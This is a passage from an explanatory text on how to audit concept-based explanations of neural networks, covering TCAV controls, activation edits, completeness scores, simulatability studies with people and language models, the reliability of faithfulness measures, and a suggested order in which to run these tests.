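For real pictures the second term is zero, so the score rises with the concept, which the CAV (1, 0) represents. A picture with activations (3, 3) scores 3. Removing the concept gives (0, 3), which scores 10, so in this test the concept appears to lower the score. A real picture without the concept would have activations (0, 0) and score 0. An auditor can reduce this risk by using small steps and checking that the edited activations are about as close to real ones as real ones are to each other.

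Even a successful edit is weak evidence that a method has found the features the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed random or close to its random starting point. On a test of precise edits to a language model's knowledge, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. Their scores for the quality of feature descriptions were also close, at 0.87 and 0.90 respectively.

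One of these baselines is only partly random, because its feature directions could move during training as long as their cosine with their starting directions stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction could therefore turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was originally perpendicular to it. Some of these directions may have come to represent real features. The result still means that an editing score needs a baseline, just as a TCAV score needs random CAVs.

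### How much of the model the concepts recover

An explanation can be correct about every concept it names and still leave out most of what the model uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score. They reduce each input to a list of concept scores, which record how strongly its activations point along each concept direction. A small network then tries to rebuild the activations from the concept scores, and the rest of the original network classifies the rebuilt activations. The score is

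completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

Completeness is 0 if the concepts are no better than guessing and 1 if they recover all of the model's accuracy. In one experiment, a classifier of film reviews had an accuracy of 0.9, and four discovered concepts had a completeness of 0.97. If guessing has an accuracy of 0.5, the four concepts alone have an accuracy of about 0.89.

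Completeness can expose a mistake that TCAV repeats under every setting. Suppose a model answers yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. With *c*₁ and *c*₂ equal to 1 or 0, its output is

*c*₁ + *c*₂ − 2*c*₁*c*₂

The output changes with *c*₁ at the rate 1 − 2*c*₂, which is +1 when the second concept is absent and −1 when it is present. If the two kinds of yes input are equally common, the TCAV score for each concept is 0.5. An analyst would report that neither concept has a consistent effect, and new pictures or controls would confirm this, even though the output depends only on these two concepts. Completeness is 0 for either concept alone and 1 for the pair. ConceptSHAP, a method used by Yeh and colleagues, divides the total completeness among the concepts according to what each adds to every possible combination of the others, so each would get 0.5 here.

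A high score can also hide disagreement between the model and its concept-based version, because the formula compares their accuracies rather than their individual answers. In a two-class task, if the model is wrong on 10% of inputs and the concept-based version is wrong on a different 10%, completeness is 1 but the two disagree on 20% of inputs. The score also depends on how much information the directions keep, regardless of which concepts they are named after. Without the threshold that Yeh and colleagues apply to the concept scores, 500 random directions are usually enough to rebuild a layer's 500 activations exactly. An auditor should therefore compare a set of concepts with an equal number of random directions.

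A method can account for most of a layer's activity and still miss the rare feature that an auditor is looking for. In a 2026 experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. They measured how well autoencoders rebuilt these activations, which is related to completeness but doesn't involve the model's accuracy. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder all reproduced about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

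Computing completeness requires activations, labelled data and gradients through the later layers, but no retraining of the original model. ConceptSHAP requires more computation, because ten concepts have 1,024 possible combinations.

### Whether people can predict the model

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. Colin and colleagues tested this with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the model's answers and then guessed its answers for seven new ones. Some participants also saw explanations with the first five pictures, but nobody saw explanations while guessing, because an explanation can give the answer away. One control group saw maps of eye-catching areas that had nothing to do with the model.

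The explanations were saliency maps and similar methods rather than concept-based ones, and their value depended on the task. One classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background instead of the animal. After three rounds, participants who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for those without explanations. Maps also helped with a leaf classifier. No method helped significantly with a network that often confused two kinds of fox. However, with about 30 people per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups in one round is at least 9 percentage points, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

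Colin and colleagues also measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels that each method ranked highest and recording how far the class score fell. The most faithful methods were not the most useful, and the relation may even have been slightly negative. An auditor therefore can't substitute a test of faithfulness for a test of usefulness, or vice versa. There is less evidence on concept-based explanations, but they cite one study with artificial images in which neither these explanations nor altered examples helped people find the features that biased a model.

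Testing one method on one task with people cost about $50, which is cheap for a single audit but expensive for comparing hundreds of settings. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the people with language models. They ran 24,560 settings for about $7, and the language models ranked the explanation methods consistently. The researchers present the language-model test as an approximation that can justify later studies with people.

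A follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), tested concepts, word-importance scores and written reasons, and found that the language models making the predictions may hardly use these explanations. For three of the four models, explanations improved the results only slightly. One model scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task and the class names. The classifier had misclassified half of the test texts, so always giving the correct answer would score 0.5. To score above 0.7, the model must also have matched more than 40% of the classifier's errors, which it presumably did because the same texts mislead both.

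Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation whose concepts were the class names, linking "Class_0" to "surgeon", for example. It contained no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat all the real concept methods. They recommend including such a baseline in future tests and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong.

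Successful prediction also can't separate concepts that always occur together, such as stripes and high-contrast edges, unless the test includes pictures that contain only one of the two.

### How reliable the tests are

Any of these tests can itself be a poor measurement. Li and colleagues used the methods psychologists use for questionnaires to examine automatic measures of faithfulness (how much altering a concept's activation changes the output) and readability (how easily people can understand a concept). They applied the measures to concepts from small language models and required a reliability of at least 0.9.

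Four measures were not consistent enough. One, a popular score for how well a language model's description of a concept predicts the concept's activations, gave different results when repeated. The other three, a gradient-based faithfulness measure and two word co-occurrence scores, varied too much between batches of text.

Passing the threshold doesn't make a measure reliable on a small sample. Li and colleagues calculated consistency across ten batches of 256 sentences. If the batches are equally variable and every pair of batches has correlation *r*, the consistency of their total is

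10*r* / (1 + 9*r*)

which reaches 0.9 when *r* is about 0.47. A measure can therefore pass with ten batches although any two of them agree only moderately, and an auditor who uses one batch may get a quite different ranking of the concepts.

The remaining faithfulness measures had an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.5 with one another. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.5 means that two measures order 75% of concept pairs the same way. Two auditors who chose different tests could therefore disagree about which concept matters more. Measures that altered the activations in the same way agreed more than others, which suggests that some of the agreement comes from the shared method.

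Faithfulness and readability were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0 and 0.3, so a concept that is easy to understand is hardly more likely to be one the model uses. Li and colleagues compared their readability measures with human ratings, and the best measures matched the ratings well. They had no such standard for faithfulness. Their evidence for the faithfulness measures is that the measures agree with each other, which could also result from a shared error.

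### Which test catches which error

The table shows which errors each test can catch when an auditor runs it carefully. "Partly" means the test can catch the error only in some cases.

| Test | Sampling noise | Biased examples | Entanglement | Wrong direction | No dependence on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random controls and mock concept sets | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| New concept sets and matched controls | Partly | Yes | Yes, if examples can separate the concepts | No | No |
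| Another estimator | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Other layers | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Scrambled weights or training labels | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Edited inputs | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the edit changes one concept | Partly | Partly |
| Edited activations | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Completeness | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Human prediction | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

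Input edits can catch the most errors because they don't use the CAV. If the TCAV score indicates that stripes raise the zebra score, but removing stripes from the image leaves the zebra score unchanged, one of the two tests is wrong, though the conflict doesn't identify the cause. Editing activations along the CAV is a much less independent check. If the CAV for "red" actually represents triangles, removing that direction will change the output of a network that uses triangles, and the auditor will still attribute the change to red.

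Planted concepts are not in the table because they test the procedure rather than a particular explanation. They require retraining, but they are the best way to find out whether an estimator tends to return the wrong direction.

### An order for limited time and access

If one failure is enough to reject an explanation, the auditor saves time by starting with the tests that have the highest chance of failure per hour of work. Suppose scrambling the weights takes 1 hour and has a 10% chance of exposing a serious problem, while training on shuffled labels takes 40 hours and has a 20% chance. If the outcomes are independent, running the weight test first takes 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37 hours on average, and running the label test first takes 40 + 0.8 × 1 = 40.8 hours. The difference grows with each additional quick test run before the long one.

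I would use the following order for a claim that a concept affects a trained model's output.

| Order | Test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit some inputs, or compare matched real ones | Outputs only |
| 2 | Redraw controls, use mock concept sets, compare estimators | Activations and gradients |
| 3 | Match the controls and test related concepts and other layers | The same, and new examples |
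| 4 | Scramble the weights several times | Permission to overwrite weights |
| 5 | Edit activations or measure completeness | Permission to edit activations; gradients and labelled data for completeness |
| 6 | Test whether people predict the model better | Outputs, the explanation and participants |
| 7 | Shuffle the training labels and retrain | Training data, code and computing power |

Input edits come first because they test the claim directly and need the least access. If 50 careful edits give a precise estimate of the effect that is close to zero, there is little reason to spend days refining a CAV. The second step is also quick, because the auditor can reuse the model's gradients for every new CAV. Matching controls takes longer, since someone has to find the pictures, but it deals with biased examples and entanglement.

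Which later steps are worth doing depends on the claim. Completeness matters if the supplier says that a list of concepts explains most of the model's decisions, but not if the auditor only wants to know whether a skin cancer network responds to rulers. A test with people matters if doctors will use the explanation to judge when the network is likely to be wrong. Shuffling labels comes last because scrambling the weights already tests whether the explanation depends on the model, and takes less computation. Retraining with the real labels and a new seed is worth doing earlier if the claim is about every network trained the same way.

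An auditor who can only send inputs to a hosted model is limited to the first and sixth tests. Edits can show that the output depends on a concept, but they can't confirm a supplier's claim that a particular internal direction represents it. To check that claim, the auditor could send the supplier concept sets and matched controls, mixed with unlabelled mock sets, and ask for the scores of all of them. The supplier wouldn't be told which sets were real, but could probably guess by looking at the pictures.
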